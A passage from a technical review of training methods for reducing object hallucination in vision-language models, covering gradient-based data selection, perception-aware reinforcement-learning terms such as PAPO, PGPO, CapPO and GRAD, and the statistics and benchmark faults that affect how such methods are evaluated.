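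On Show-o, adding image generation lowered the POPE score by 2.7 points, and PAM recovered 1.7 of them. Using random positions instead recovered only 0.4, so the choice of positions mattered. PAM scored 0.2 points higher than partly separate parameters, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.8. On Janus-Pro, which uses a separate encoder to understand images, PAM and random projection scored almost the same.

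This is some evidence that reducing gradient conflict can reduce object hallucination, but the conflict came from learning to generate images, so a vision-language model that outputs only text does not have it. Even on Show-o, PAM scored below the version trained only to understand images.

### Choosing training data by gradient similarity

A developer can also use the inner product before training to select examples that should help with a particular task. The evidence on whether this reduces hallucination in vision-language models consists of the POPE scores reported in *ICONS* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2025).

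ICONS first trains a model briefly on a random 5 per cent of the data. It then computes a gradient for every training example and for validation examples from each target task, and compresses the gradients with a random projection. An example's influence on a task is the average cosine similarity between its gradient and that task's validation gradients. The example gets a vote from each task on which it ranks in the top 20 per cent, and ICONS keeps the 20 per cent of examples with the most votes. Voting worked better than adding the raw influence scores, whose scale varied widely between tasks.

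| Training data | POPE, all data | POPE, random 20% | POPE, ICONS 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-665K | 86.4 | 84.7 | 87.5 |
| Vision-Flan-186K | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| Cambrian-7M | 86.5 | 86.4 | 86.2 |

ICONS beat the full dataset only on LLaVA-665K, where it also beat a version that compared hidden states instead of gradients, which scored 86.3. On the other two datasets, ICONS did not beat random selection by a meaningful margin. POPE was one of the target tasks, so the selection could favour examples that suit its yes/no format. Wu and colleagues do not test hallucination in descriptions. Lee and Hwang test it for a method that selects examples by how much the image helps to predict the answer, which needs no gradients for the selection.

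Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, used gradient similarity to teach text-only models to say "I don't know". They first found questions that a model usually got wrong and replaced the answers with refusals. They then selected the examples whose gradients were most similar to the average gradient for such refusals:

$$I_{\text{ref}}(x) = \nabla L(x) \cdot \bar g_{\text{unknown}}.$$

Learning to refuse these questions can also make a model refuse questions it could answer. GRAIT therefore computes a second score, $\nabla L(x) \cdot (\bar g_{\text{unknown}} - \bar g_{\text{known}})$, where $\bar g_{\text{known}}$ is the average gradient for refusing questions that the model answers correctly. Examples with a higher score get more weight in the loss.

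These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model refused nearly all the remaining questions.

| Method | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 |
| GRAIT without gradient-based selection | 64.1 | 21.4 |
| GRAIT without the weights | 49.6 | 7.0 |

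Gradient-based selection accounts for a little over half of the drop in wrong answers and most of the drop in correct ones. Weighting the examples recovered less than one percentage point of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between an example's influence on refusing unknown questions and its influence on refusing known ones. Because the two effects are so strongly correlated, reweighting the examples can do little to separate them.

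GRAIT has not been tested on vision-language models. A version for images could train a model to say it cannot tell whether a small or blurred object is present. Its developers would have to check how often the model then refused to name clearly visible objects.

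## Rewarding dependence on the image in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for vision-language models often uses questions with checkable answers, and the reward depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is right. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of the response, including the tokens that describe the image.

Suppose a picture shows three forks and two spoons, and the question is how many pieces of cutlery there are. The model samples two answers: "two forks and three spoons, so five" and "three forks and two spoons, so six". The first misreads the picture but gets a reward of 1 for the correct total, while the second describes the picture correctly but gets 0. If these are the only two answers in the group, their advantages are +1 and −1, so training makes the misreading more likely and the correct reading less likely. Over many questions, misreading usually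 lowers the reward, so training discourages it, but only indirectly.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning*, looked for signs that this limits training. They gave a model detailed image descriptions, written by a stronger model, for questions it had answered wrongly. They call the share of errors corrected this way the model's perceptual headroom. Reinforcement learning tended to improve scores less on benchmarks where this headroom was larger. On HallusionBench, the descriptions corrected 73 per cent of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors. That figure is probably too high, because each error had four chances of correction (two describers, with and without the image) and switching a wrong answer to a yes/no question makes it right.

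In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on about 39,000 questions, then examined by hand 200 of its wrong answers on geometry, mathematics, science and logic benchmarks. In 67 per cent of them the main fault was perceptual, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a figure. The rest were faults in reasoning or arithmetic, or final answers that contradicted the model's own steps.

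The share of errors that are perceptual varies with the model and the test. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 classified 51 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista as perceptual. Training with GRPO left that share almost unchanged.

### PAPO's masked-image term

Wang and colleagues' method, PAPO, adds an incentive to depend on the image. It runs each sampled answer through the model a second time with a masked image, $I_{\text{mask}}$, in which each 14-pixel square has a 60 per cent chance of being black. With $\pi$ for the model's distribution given the clear image and $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ for its distribution given the masked one, training maximises

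$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{mask}}) - \eta_1 H[\pi] - \eta_2 H[\pi_{\text{mask}}].$$

The KL term has the opposite sign from the usual penalty, so it pushes the two distributions apart. $H$ is entropy, and the last two terms keep it low.

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over the whole vocabulary at every position. PAPO instead estimates it from the words the model sampled. The paper defines

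$$r = \frac{\pi(\text{word})}{\pi_{\text{mask}}(\text{word})}$$

and uses $r - \log r - 1$ as the estimate. This is 0.90 at $r = 3$, 0 at $r = 1$ and 0.43 at $r = \tfrac{1}{3}$.

The printed ratio appears to be inverted. The estimator comes from Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), which puts the distribution that produced the samples in the denominator. PAPO samples words with the clear image, so the ratio should be $\pi_{\text{mask}}/\pi$, as it is in Tu and colleagues' version.

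For example, suppose the model gives "green" probability 0.75 and "yellow" 0.25 with the clear image, and the reverse with the masked one. The true divergence is $0.5 \log 3 \approx 0.55$. The printed version averages $0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.43 \approx 0.78$, while the corrected one averages $0.75 \times 0.43 + 0.25 \times 0.90 \approx 0.55$.

The choice also changes the gradient. In this table, "push" is the derivative with respect to the word's log-probability under the clear image, before multiplying by $\gamma$.

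| Probability with clear image, relative to masked | Printed: value | Printed: push | Corrected: value | Corrected: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 94.4 | +99 | 3.6 | +0.99 |
| 3 times | 0.90 | +2 | 0.43 | +0.67 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 0.43 | −0.67 | 0.90 | −2 |

The README for the team's released code, *PAPO* (2025), does not make clear which ratio the program computes. Anyone reusing the paper's value of $\gamma$ should first check the ratio in the code.

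Both versions are positive whether the ratio is above or below 1, so they reward any effect of the image on a word, whether or not the word is true. If the model mistakes a fold in a tablecloth for a fork, "fork" may be three times as likely with the clear image, and the term makes it more likely still. If the model writes "fork" even though the clear image lowers its probability, the term lowers it further, as it should if there is no fork. But the term would also suppress a true word when the model finds the object hard to recognise. PAPO applies the term to both right and wrong answers, and only the reward distinguishes between them.

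This term has zero gradient when the image makes no difference, so a model that ignored its images entirely would learn nothing from it. By contrast, the image comparison in mDPO produces a strong gradient when the clear and damaged images give the same result.

### How training collapses

The divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising it by making its words ever less likely under the masked image, without using the clear image any better. With $\gamma = 0.02$ and the printed ratio, a word that is 51 times as likely with the clear image as with the masked one gets as strong a push from this term as from an advantage of +1. The corrected ratio limits the upward push to 0.02. It allows large downward pushes, but only on words that the model gives a low probability and therefore seldom samples.

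When a 7B training run collapsed, the model began mixing unrelated words and numbers into its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini rated its answers about 18 per cent less relevant to the question than those of a GRPO-trained model, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from word to word.

Wang and colleagues identify several signs of collapse:

- The perception loss drops sharply. (The paper also describes the divergence as falling, but the loss has the opposite sign, so the divergence itself should be rising.)
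- The training reward falls.
- A growing share of words hits GRPO's upper limit on how far their probabilities can move. The researchers treat this as an early warning.
- Entropy rises with both the clear and the masked image.

A larger weight, a larger model and a completely black image all make collapse more likely. Without entropy terms, $\gamma = 0.02$ was safe for the 3B model but not for the 7B model. At 0.04, the 3B model collapsed to an average accuracy of 34.4 per cent, against 47.9 with plain GRPO, and the entropy terms could not prevent it. The PAPO example in Hugging Face's TRL training library sets the weight to 0.1 and masks only 30 per cent of the image. Unless the library scales the term differently, a developer who copied those settings would be using 2.5 times the weight that caused this collapse.

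### What the entropy terms change

Wang and colleagues tried four ways of stabilising the 7B model at $\gamma = 0.02$:

| Added to PAPO | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty towards the original model | 60.4 |
| Entropy term for the clear image | 61.1 |
| Entropy term for the masked image | Collapse delayed, not prevented |
| Both entropy terms | 61.7 |

Both terms together need a large enough weight. At 0.01 the run still collapsed late in training, while 0.03 and 0.05 prevented it.

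The second entropy term, computed from the masked probabilities, may contribute nothing. According to the README, the code by default does not recompute these probabilities during an update. They therefore count as constants, and the term has no gradient. If the published runs used this default, the difference between 61.1 and 61.7 is probably due to chance, as is the delay attributed to the masked term alone.

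The first term may also work differently from its description. The paper estimates entropy from the log-probabilities of the sampled words (and omits the minus sign that its stated aim requires). The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over freshly sampled words, so the term does not lower entropy at the first update. If training takes several updates on the same answers, later updates pull the model back towards the version that generated those answers. This would slow sudden changes, which could be enough to prevent a collapse.

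### Accuracy and perception errors

The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks, with the vision-centred part of one benchmark counted again as a ninth score. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for drifting from the original model and skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

| Model and baseline | Baseline (%) | With PAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
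| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO without drift penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO without drift penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO with one entropy term | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results as relative gains of 4.4 to 17.5 per cent. The 17.5 per cent figure comes from comparing PAPO with a DAPO run that had collapsed. Once DAPO had its own entropy term, PAPO's lead shrank from 8.2 points to 0.9. On the 7B model, removing GRPO's drift penalty helped almost as much as adding PAPO. The gains on the 3B model are more convincing, at 2 to 3 points in every setting.

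Much of the 7B model's gain over ordinary GRPO comes from one test of counting objects in synthetic scenes. Accuracy on that test rose from 73.9 to 89.8 per cent, while the average of the other eight scores rose by only 1.3 points. Counting is at least closely related to hallucination, since stating the wrong number of objects is an attribute error.

Other teams have reported mixed results for PAPO. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, trained PAPO themselves and found that it scored 0.9 points higher than DAPO on the 7B model and 1.4 points higher on the 3B model. Tu and colleagues found that a 7B PAPO model scored about a point lower than their own GRPO model on both mathematical and general questions.

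Moderate masking worked best in the ablations. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the 3B model scored 49.3 per cent when PAPO masked 60 per cent of the image, 48.9 at 80 per cent and 48.5 with a black image. Masking random squares worked better than masking the most prominent objects. The method made each training step 19 per cent slower on the 3B model and 42 per cent slower on the 7B one.

PAPO could have taught models to use the image even when it is irrelevant. To test this, Wang and colleagues paired text-only questions with images of random noise. PAPO scored 1.4 points above GRPO on the 3B model and 0.2 points below it on the 7B model, so there was no sign of this problem.

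In the manual comparison with GRPO, PAPO made 30.5 per cent fewer perception errors. PAPO was also checked on 60 questions where GRPO had made perception errors. It answered 41 per cent correctly, made perception errors on 24 per cent and made other kinds of error on 25 per cent. Part of the improvement would occur without PAPO, because the models sample their answers at random and GRPO would also correct some of its mistakes on a second attempt. A fairer test would also count the questions that only PAPO misread.

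None of these figures is a hallucination rate. The first cutlery answer counts as correct on the benchmark despite making two false statements about the picture, and the second counts as wrong although it describes the picture accurately. Accuracy and hallucination do not always improve together. In the experiments with *Ground What You See*, one improved while the other worsened after plain GRPO. Wang and colleagues do not report results on POPE, CHAIR or any other hallucination benchmark, so PAPO's effect on hallucination remains untested.

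### Weighting words, matching captions and aligning attention

Other methods avoid maximising an unbounded divergence. Ye and colleagues' PGPO gives more of the advantage to words that depend on the image. Tu and colleagues' CapPO makes answers based on the image agree with answers based on a caption. Yang and colleagues' GRAD makes weaker answers attend to the same parts of the image as the best answer in the group. Each row below uses a different set of benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

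| Method | Model | Baseline | Baseline accuracy (%) | With the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 52.7 | 54.7 |
| CapPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| GRAD | Qwen3-VL-4B | GRPO | 57.0 | 59.5 |

#### PGPO

PGPO applies to reinforcement learning the idea that Lee and Hwang used in supervised fine-tuning. It measures each word's visual dependence by hiding the image tokens from the model's attention and estimating the KL divergence between the predictions with and without them. It compresses the scores with a logarithm, then rescales them within each answer so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A word with score $d$ gets the weight

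$$\omega(d) = \begin{cases} d/0.4 & \text{if } d < 0.4, \\ 1 + 2\,\dfrac{d - 0.4}{0.6} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

PGPO scales the weights so that they average 1, then multiplies the answer's advantage by each word's weight. For four words with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, the final weights are 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67.

PGPO does not reward dependence directly, so a model cannot raise its reward by inflating the scores. But the weights magnify penalties as well as credit. In the second cutlery answer, the words "three forks" probably depend heavily on the image, so PGPO would penalise them strongly for the error in arithmetic. The rescaling also gives at least one word in every answer the maximum score, even if the answer hardly uses the image.

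Ye and colleagues argue that the weights reduce noise in the gradient. Their proof assumes weights of about 1 on image-dependent words and nearly 0 on the rest, but the method requires the weights to average 1, and these would average less. If all words have uncorrelated gradients of similar size, uneven weights increase the noise. In the example, the squared weights sum to 8.1, compared with 4 for equal weights.

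The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. On MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, the 3B model scored 58.8 per cent with DAPO and 62.1 with PGPO. Reducing the low weights alone gave 60.3, and boosting the high weights alone gave 59.0. The threshold needs tuning, since raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score to 56.1. The paper's headline gain of 18.7 per cent is in percentage points, measured against models with no reinforcement learning. PGPO beats VPPO, an earlier method that drops the gradient on words that depend less on the image, by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

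Ye and colleagues also had an untrained 3B model describe 5,000 COCO images. Words for objects that were present had higher visual dependence on average than words for invented ones. This supports using dependence as a signal, but they do not report how often the model hallucinated after PGPO.

#### CapPO

CapPO starts with a caption $c$ for each training image, written by the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which also sees the question. It then minimises

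$$L_{\text{cap}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(o \mid I, q)\,\|\,\pi(o \mid c, q)\big),$$

where $o$ is the sampled answer and $q$ the question. PAPO pushes the model away from what it would say with a poor view of the image, and CapPO pulls it towards what it would say with a good description. Since CapPO's divergence cannot fall below zero, the term cannot run away as PAPO's can. However, a model could also satisfy it by ignoring both the image and the caption, and any false detail in a caption becomes part of the target.

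CapPO also multiplies each answer's advantage by $e^{-0.1 D}$ if the answer is good and $e^{0.1 D}$ if it is bad, where $D$ is the answer's average divergence, standardised within its group. A good answer one standard deviation above the group's average divergence therefore keeps about 90 per cent of its advantage. On the 7B model, the caption loss alone raised GRPO's average from 54.7 to 55.3 per cent, the adjusted advantages alone raised it to 55.0, and both together raised it to 56.4.

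A strong captioner helped but was not essential. The average was 56.0 when the 7B model wrote its own captions and 55.6 when a 3B model wrote them. With the 3B model's captions, accuracy on general questions was slightly below GRPO's.

CapPO has the clearest evidence of better perception among these methods. On MathVista's 1,000 questions, GRPO made 299 errors and CapPO made 264. GPT-5 classified about 153 of GRPO's errors as perceptual, and about 121 of CapPO's. If those classifications are correct, fewer perceptual errors account for nearly all of the improvement. Tu and colleagues did not test hallucination separately.

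#### GRAD

Yang and colleagues argue that a reward affects the model's attention to the image only through the output logits, so the signal must pass backwards through everything between the logits and the attention. Adding a loss on the attention itself gives the attention a direct gradient.

For each question, GRAD selects the sampled answer with the highest reward, or the shortest of these if several tie. It averages that answer's attention over all its words and over the last layer's attention heads, then rescales it to add up to 1 over the image tokens. The result, $\hat p$, is the target for every answer $i$ with a negative advantage:

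$$L_{\text{GRAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(-A_i, 0)\; D_{\text{JS}}(\bar p_i \,\|\, \hat p),$$

where $\bar p_i$ is that answer's own average attention and $N$ is the number of such answers. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL that never exceeds $\log 2$. Worse answers get a stronger pull, and training minimises the loss alongside GRPO's.

The method depends on the model having attended to the right part of the image when it produced the best answer. In the cutlery example, GRAD would pull the attention pattern of the accurate description towards that of the misreading. The rescaling also removes differences between answers in total attention to the image. An answer that relies almost entirely on text could therefore match the target perfectly, so the loss does not directly counter a strong language prior.

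The choice of target affects performance. On the 2B model, GRPO averaged 46.5 per cent over seven benchmarks and GRAD averaged 49.4. Extending GRAD's loss to attention on text lowered its average to 47.9, and also replacing the best answer with a random one lowered it to 45.5, below GRPO. OPAD, an earlier method that preserves the attention patterns of successful answers and pushes away from those of failed ones, scored 46.1.

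Perceptual headroom fell on five of the seven benchmarks after GRAD and on two after GRPO, which suggests some improvement in perception. On PerceptionBench, a test of fine visual detail, the 4B model scored 27.9 per cent with GRAD and 25.7 with GRPO, but 29.1 with Vision-SR1, which adds a reward for perception. All these results come from one random seed. Yang and colleagues measured the original models' headroom on HallusionBench but did not compare the trained models on it.

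## Testing whether an added term reduced hallucination

A lower hallucination rate after training with a new loss term may be mostly due to something else. The model may have trained on cleaner answers than before or learned to write less, or the drop may come from random variation between training runs. Many published experiments fail to rule out at least one of these explanations.

### A test procedure

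1. Start every run from the same base model, with the same data and number of updates. If the term needs extra computation, add a second control that trains for longer, until it has used as much computing time.
2. For the control, set the term's weight to zero and change nothing else. Any new training answers stay in, and the same parts of the model stay frozen.
3. Choose the weight using images that the final test does not include, and tune the control's learning rate just as thoroughly.
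4. Train both versions with at least three random seeds, and report every run.
5. Generate answers with the same prompt, token limit and rule for picking words, then compare answers of similar length.
6. Report object recall beside the hallucination rate. For yes/no questions, report false "yes" and false "no" answers separately.
7. Test general abilities such as reading text, counting and interpreting charts.
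8. Fine-tune both versions briefly on other data and repeat the hallucination tests, as Fang and colleagues did for SARE.

The most important control is a training run with the added term's weight set to zero. Without a control of this kind, the contrastive terms in SANTA, the video method, would have been credited with gains that came from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Length and recall

Suppose a picture contains ten labelled objects and no fork. One model describes it as "a plate of broccoli on a table", and another as "a plate of broccoli on a table, with a glass, a napkin, a candle, a bowl and a fork".

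| | Short caption | Long caption |
|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 3 | 8 |
| Objects invented | 0 | 1 |
| Invented share of objects | 0% | 12.5% |
| Counts as a hallucinated caption | No | Yes |
| Recall | 30% | 70% |

Both CHAIR scores favour the short caption, although the long one names more than twice as many real objects.

Length affects the per-caption score even when accuracy stays the same. If each object a model mentions has a probability $e$ of being invented, independently of the others, a caption with $n$ objects contains at least one invention with probability

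$$1 - (1-e)^n.$$

If each object a caption names has an independent probability $e = 0.1$ of being hallucinated, a caption naming eight objects has a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one hallucination, and a caption naming five has a 41 per cent chance. A loss term that only taught the model to stop three objects earlier would lower the measured hallucination rate by 16 percentage points without making the model more accurate about any object. Shorter captions probably explain part of the large gains from the end-of-sequence method, which roughly halved the length of some models' captions.

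Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, looked for this pattern in six methods that act at answer time. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, methods with higher recall tended to have a larger share of captions with a hallucination (a correlation of 0.73), and those with higher Cover on AMBER tended to have higher Hal scores (0.70). These correlations rest on only a handful of methods. Two of the methods reduced hallucination while keeping CHAIR recall roughly steady, so the trade-off is not inevitable. The study did not include training methods.

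A fair comparison measures hallucination in the new model and the control at the same recall. Researchers can cap the control's captions at several lengths, plot hallucination against recall, and check whether the new model falls below that curve. Yue and colleagues made a simpler version of this comparison by cutting the original model's captions short.

### HalFscore

HalFscore, from *PerturboLLaVA*, counts errors and omissions together. It uses 1,000 images with long human-written descriptions. GPT-4o breaks the model's caption and the human description into triplets, such as (clock, on, wall) or (mirror, is, pink), and joins each set into a graph of objects, attributes and relations. It then matches the two graphs. With $C_{\text{gen}}$ for the concepts in the caption and $C_{\text{gt}}$ for those in the description,

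$$P = \frac{|C_{\text{gen}} \cap C_{\text{gt}}|}{|C_{\text{gen}}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|C_{\text{gen}} \cap C_{\text{gt}}|}{|C_{\text{gt}}|}, \qquad \text{HalFscore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Applied to objects alone, the formula gives the short broccoli caption 0.46 and the long one 0.78, reversing CHAIR's order.

The formula counts every concept missing from the human description as a hallucination, including true details that the annotator left out. This may be why even the best model in the paper's comparison, Ovis1.6, had a precision of 61.5 per cent. In a small human study of four models, HalFscore's precision correlated at 0.81 with people's judgements, compared with 0.72 for MMHal-Bench's rating.

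A combined score can also hide a large difference. RLAIF-V produced half as many hallucinated captions as PerturboLLaVA on CHAIR, yet their HalFscores were almost equal, at 51.9 and 52.2. The control with unrelated text barely changed CHAIR but raised HalFscore's precision from 53.3 to 57.1 per cent, more than half of the full method's gain. Developers should therefore report precision and recall separately, alongside a measure that does not depend on GPT-4o.

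### Sampling error

A test on 500 images is a sample of all the images a model might see. If the measured hallucination rate is $p$ on $n$ captions, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $n = 500$, the standard error of a rate is about 2.24 percentage points. The squared standard errors add when taking the difference between two such independent rates, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 2.24 \approx 3.2$ points.

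| Observed fall | Size in standard errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.9 | −3.2 to 9.2 |
| 8 points | 2.5 | 1.8 to 14.2 |

A 3-point fall is weak evidence, since chance alone would often produce one. An 8-point fall is much stronger.

Two models tested on the same images tend to find the same ones difficult, and a paired test removes this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference on each question and taking the standard error of those differences. Suppose the control hallucinates on 250 of 500 images and the new model on 235. Only the images on which they disagree matter. If the control alone fails on $b = 55$ and the new model alone fails on $c = 40$, the standard error is

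$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{95 - 0.45}}{500} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

The 3-point gain is still uncertain, but an 8-point gain with a similar number of disagreements would be about four standard errors from zero. Readers can run this test only if researchers release the result for each image as well as the averages.

POPE results are less precise than they look because the test asks six questions about each image. At 87 per cent accuracy on 3,000 questions, the formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points. If a model's six answers about an image were always all right or all wrong, the true standard error would be $\sqrt{6}$ times as large, or 1.5 points. The actual value lies between the two. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Averaging POPE's three settings reduces the error less than averaging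 three independent tests would, because all three settings use the same "yes" questions. A lead of a few tenths of a point on POPE, which is common in papers on preference training, is therefore a poor reason to choose a method.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. For yes/no questions, researchers can remove some noise by scoring the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of scoring a sampled word.

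These calculations leave out variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one run of each version adds a standard error of 2.8 points. Using three runs of each reduces it to 1.6 points.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Some of POPE's labels are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel its 500 COCO images. Of the questions with the answer "yes", 9.3 per cent named an object that was not there, such as "broccoli" for parsley on a plate, and 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. For "no" questions the figures were 1.7 and 4.3 per cent. Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous questions changed the ranking of 17 models considerably:

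| Model | POPE F1 (rank) | RePOPE F1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |

InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54 per cent of POPE's questions and InternVL2.5-78B to 44 per cent. Most of POPE's wrong labels are "yes" where the answer should be "no", so its scores favour models that answer "yes" more often. Some of the "no" answers counted as errors for cautious models, such as those trained with OPA-DPO, may therefore be correct.

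Mohammad and Younis (2026) reached a similar conclusion in their audit, *Shift-Reliance Alignment*. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to check questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label, and estimate that 8.5 per cent of POPE's labels are wrong or ambiguous. The estimate is rough, because more than half of it comes from five errors among 92 randomly chosen control questions.

Their other results raise doubts about COCO. They asked 21 models about objects that the scene suggested but that were absent, such as a remote control in a living room. All 21 answered correctly on about 70 per cent of these questions for COCO images, but on only 31 per cent for OpenImages and 35 to 41 per cent for Objects365. COCO may be easier because so much training data includes its images, but Mohammad and Younis did not test this. Several training methods, including ACFT, use COCO images for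 both training and testing. Even when the training and test images do not overlap, a model can learn which objects COCO's annotators tend to label, so at least one test should use another collection.

General-ability tests have faults too. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, removed the images from MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark designed to require them. On 20.2 per cent of the questions, three models were as accurate on average without the image as with it. Randomly shuffling the image-free results across questions gave 17.0 per cent, so only about three percentage points need an explanation other than chance. On another 134 of the 1,500 questions, every readable answer gave the same option, which differed from the labelled answer. People still need to check these labels, because different models often make the same mistake.

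Using a model as the judge adds another source of error. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.5-Flash agreed with human graders on 95.5 per cent of 200 answers, and in *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 matched the human consensus on 97 per cent of another 200. Errors at this rate do little harm if they affect both versions equally. If a judge wrongly reverses 4.5 per cent of its verdicts at random, a true fall from 20 to 16 per cent appears as a fall from 22.7 to 19.1. A judge that favours one version's style is a greater danger, so a human check should cover answers from the control and the new model separately, without telling the graders which model produced each answer.

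Simple text matching can introduce the same bias. When Degtiarev and colleagues replaced their judge with exact matching, all the discrepancies came from one model that sometimes answered in prose. A loss term that changes how a model phrases its answers could cause such discrepancies in only one arm of an experiment.

### Testing the mechanism

A method can improve a score for reasons other than the one its designers give. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores a model gives with a damaged image or misleading prompt from its usual scores, is an example. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argued that the method's improvements on POPE were misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) then tested the mechanism directly.

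One test measured whether the subtraction pushed a model's false "yes" answers to POPE questions towards "no" more than its true ones. For VCD, the best-known version, a random false "yes" was pushed harder than a random true one 52.3 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In captioning, random noise of similar size worked as well as the subtraction or better. Most of the improvement came from a rule that limits the model to its more probable words, which makes sampling behave more like always choosing the top word.

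The researchers also checked that their test could detect a real effect. They added an artificial correction that did target false answers, then weakened it until the test could no longer detect it. Without this check, a null result might only mean that the measurement was too crude.

The same approach works for training. A researcher records the quantity the term should change, then trains another model with a placebo version of the term, which keeps its side effects but removes the information that is supposed to reduce hallucination.

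| Method | Quantity to record | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Image-negative emphasis | Share of the gradient from image-negative words | The same weights, shuffled among the words of each answer |
| SARE | Gradient norm of the loss on false phrases | A parameter shift of the same length in a random direction |
| ACPO | Probability of the chosen answer | A constant coefficient equal to the adaptive one's average |
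| *Ground What You See* | Gradient similarity between examples | Positives and negatives assigned at random |

Suppose SARE halves the gradient norm and the random shift leaves it unchanged. If hallucinations return equally slowly after both, the gradient norm is not the reason for the slow return. If they return more slowly only after SARE, that supports the gradient-norm explanation, but the lower norm may still be a side effect of something else.

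The stronger test changes the recorded quantity by a different method. For SARE, researchers would add an explicit gradient-norm penalty and adjust it to reach the same norm without the worst-case shift. Fan and colleagues tried such a penalty on a text-only model and reproduced only part of the benefit. Researchers can also vary the added term's weight over several runs and check whether hallucination changes with the recorded quantity at matched recall.

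Diagnostic benchmarks can test more specific predictions. A term that weakens the language prior should raise a model's PriorRobust score on DO-Bench, the test by Wang and colleagues, and have less effect on its PerceptionAbility score. But DO-Bench has only 124 scenes, so a change of a few points on either score could be noise.

### Newer models and independent replications

LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, is still a standard test model. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026), from November, reports its main results on LLaVA-1.5 and the equally old InstructBLIP. Using the same model makes papers easier to compare, but newer models have different encoders, training data and habits. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) gives these scores for three of them, before applying its own method:

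| Model | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Average caption length | POPE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.6 | 144 | 83.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 26.2 | 146 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.1 | 326 | 89.8 |

Qwen3.5-9B has the best POPE accuracy but by far the worst CHAIR score, and its captions are more than twice as long as the other models'. Caption length does not explain the whole difference, because Qwen3.5-9B also has the highest error rate per object, at 10.6 per cent compared with 7.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL.

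Baselines also vary between papers. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a rate of 47.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, nearly twice the figure in the table. Different prompts, token limits or model sizes could explain the difference. A researcher who copies a baseline from another paper could therefore overstate or understate an improvement by 20 points.

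Independent replications of the training methods are scarce, and those that exist are usually baselines in papers promoting a competing method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained DPO, mDPO and CHiP under the same settings, on about 5,000 preference pairs. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

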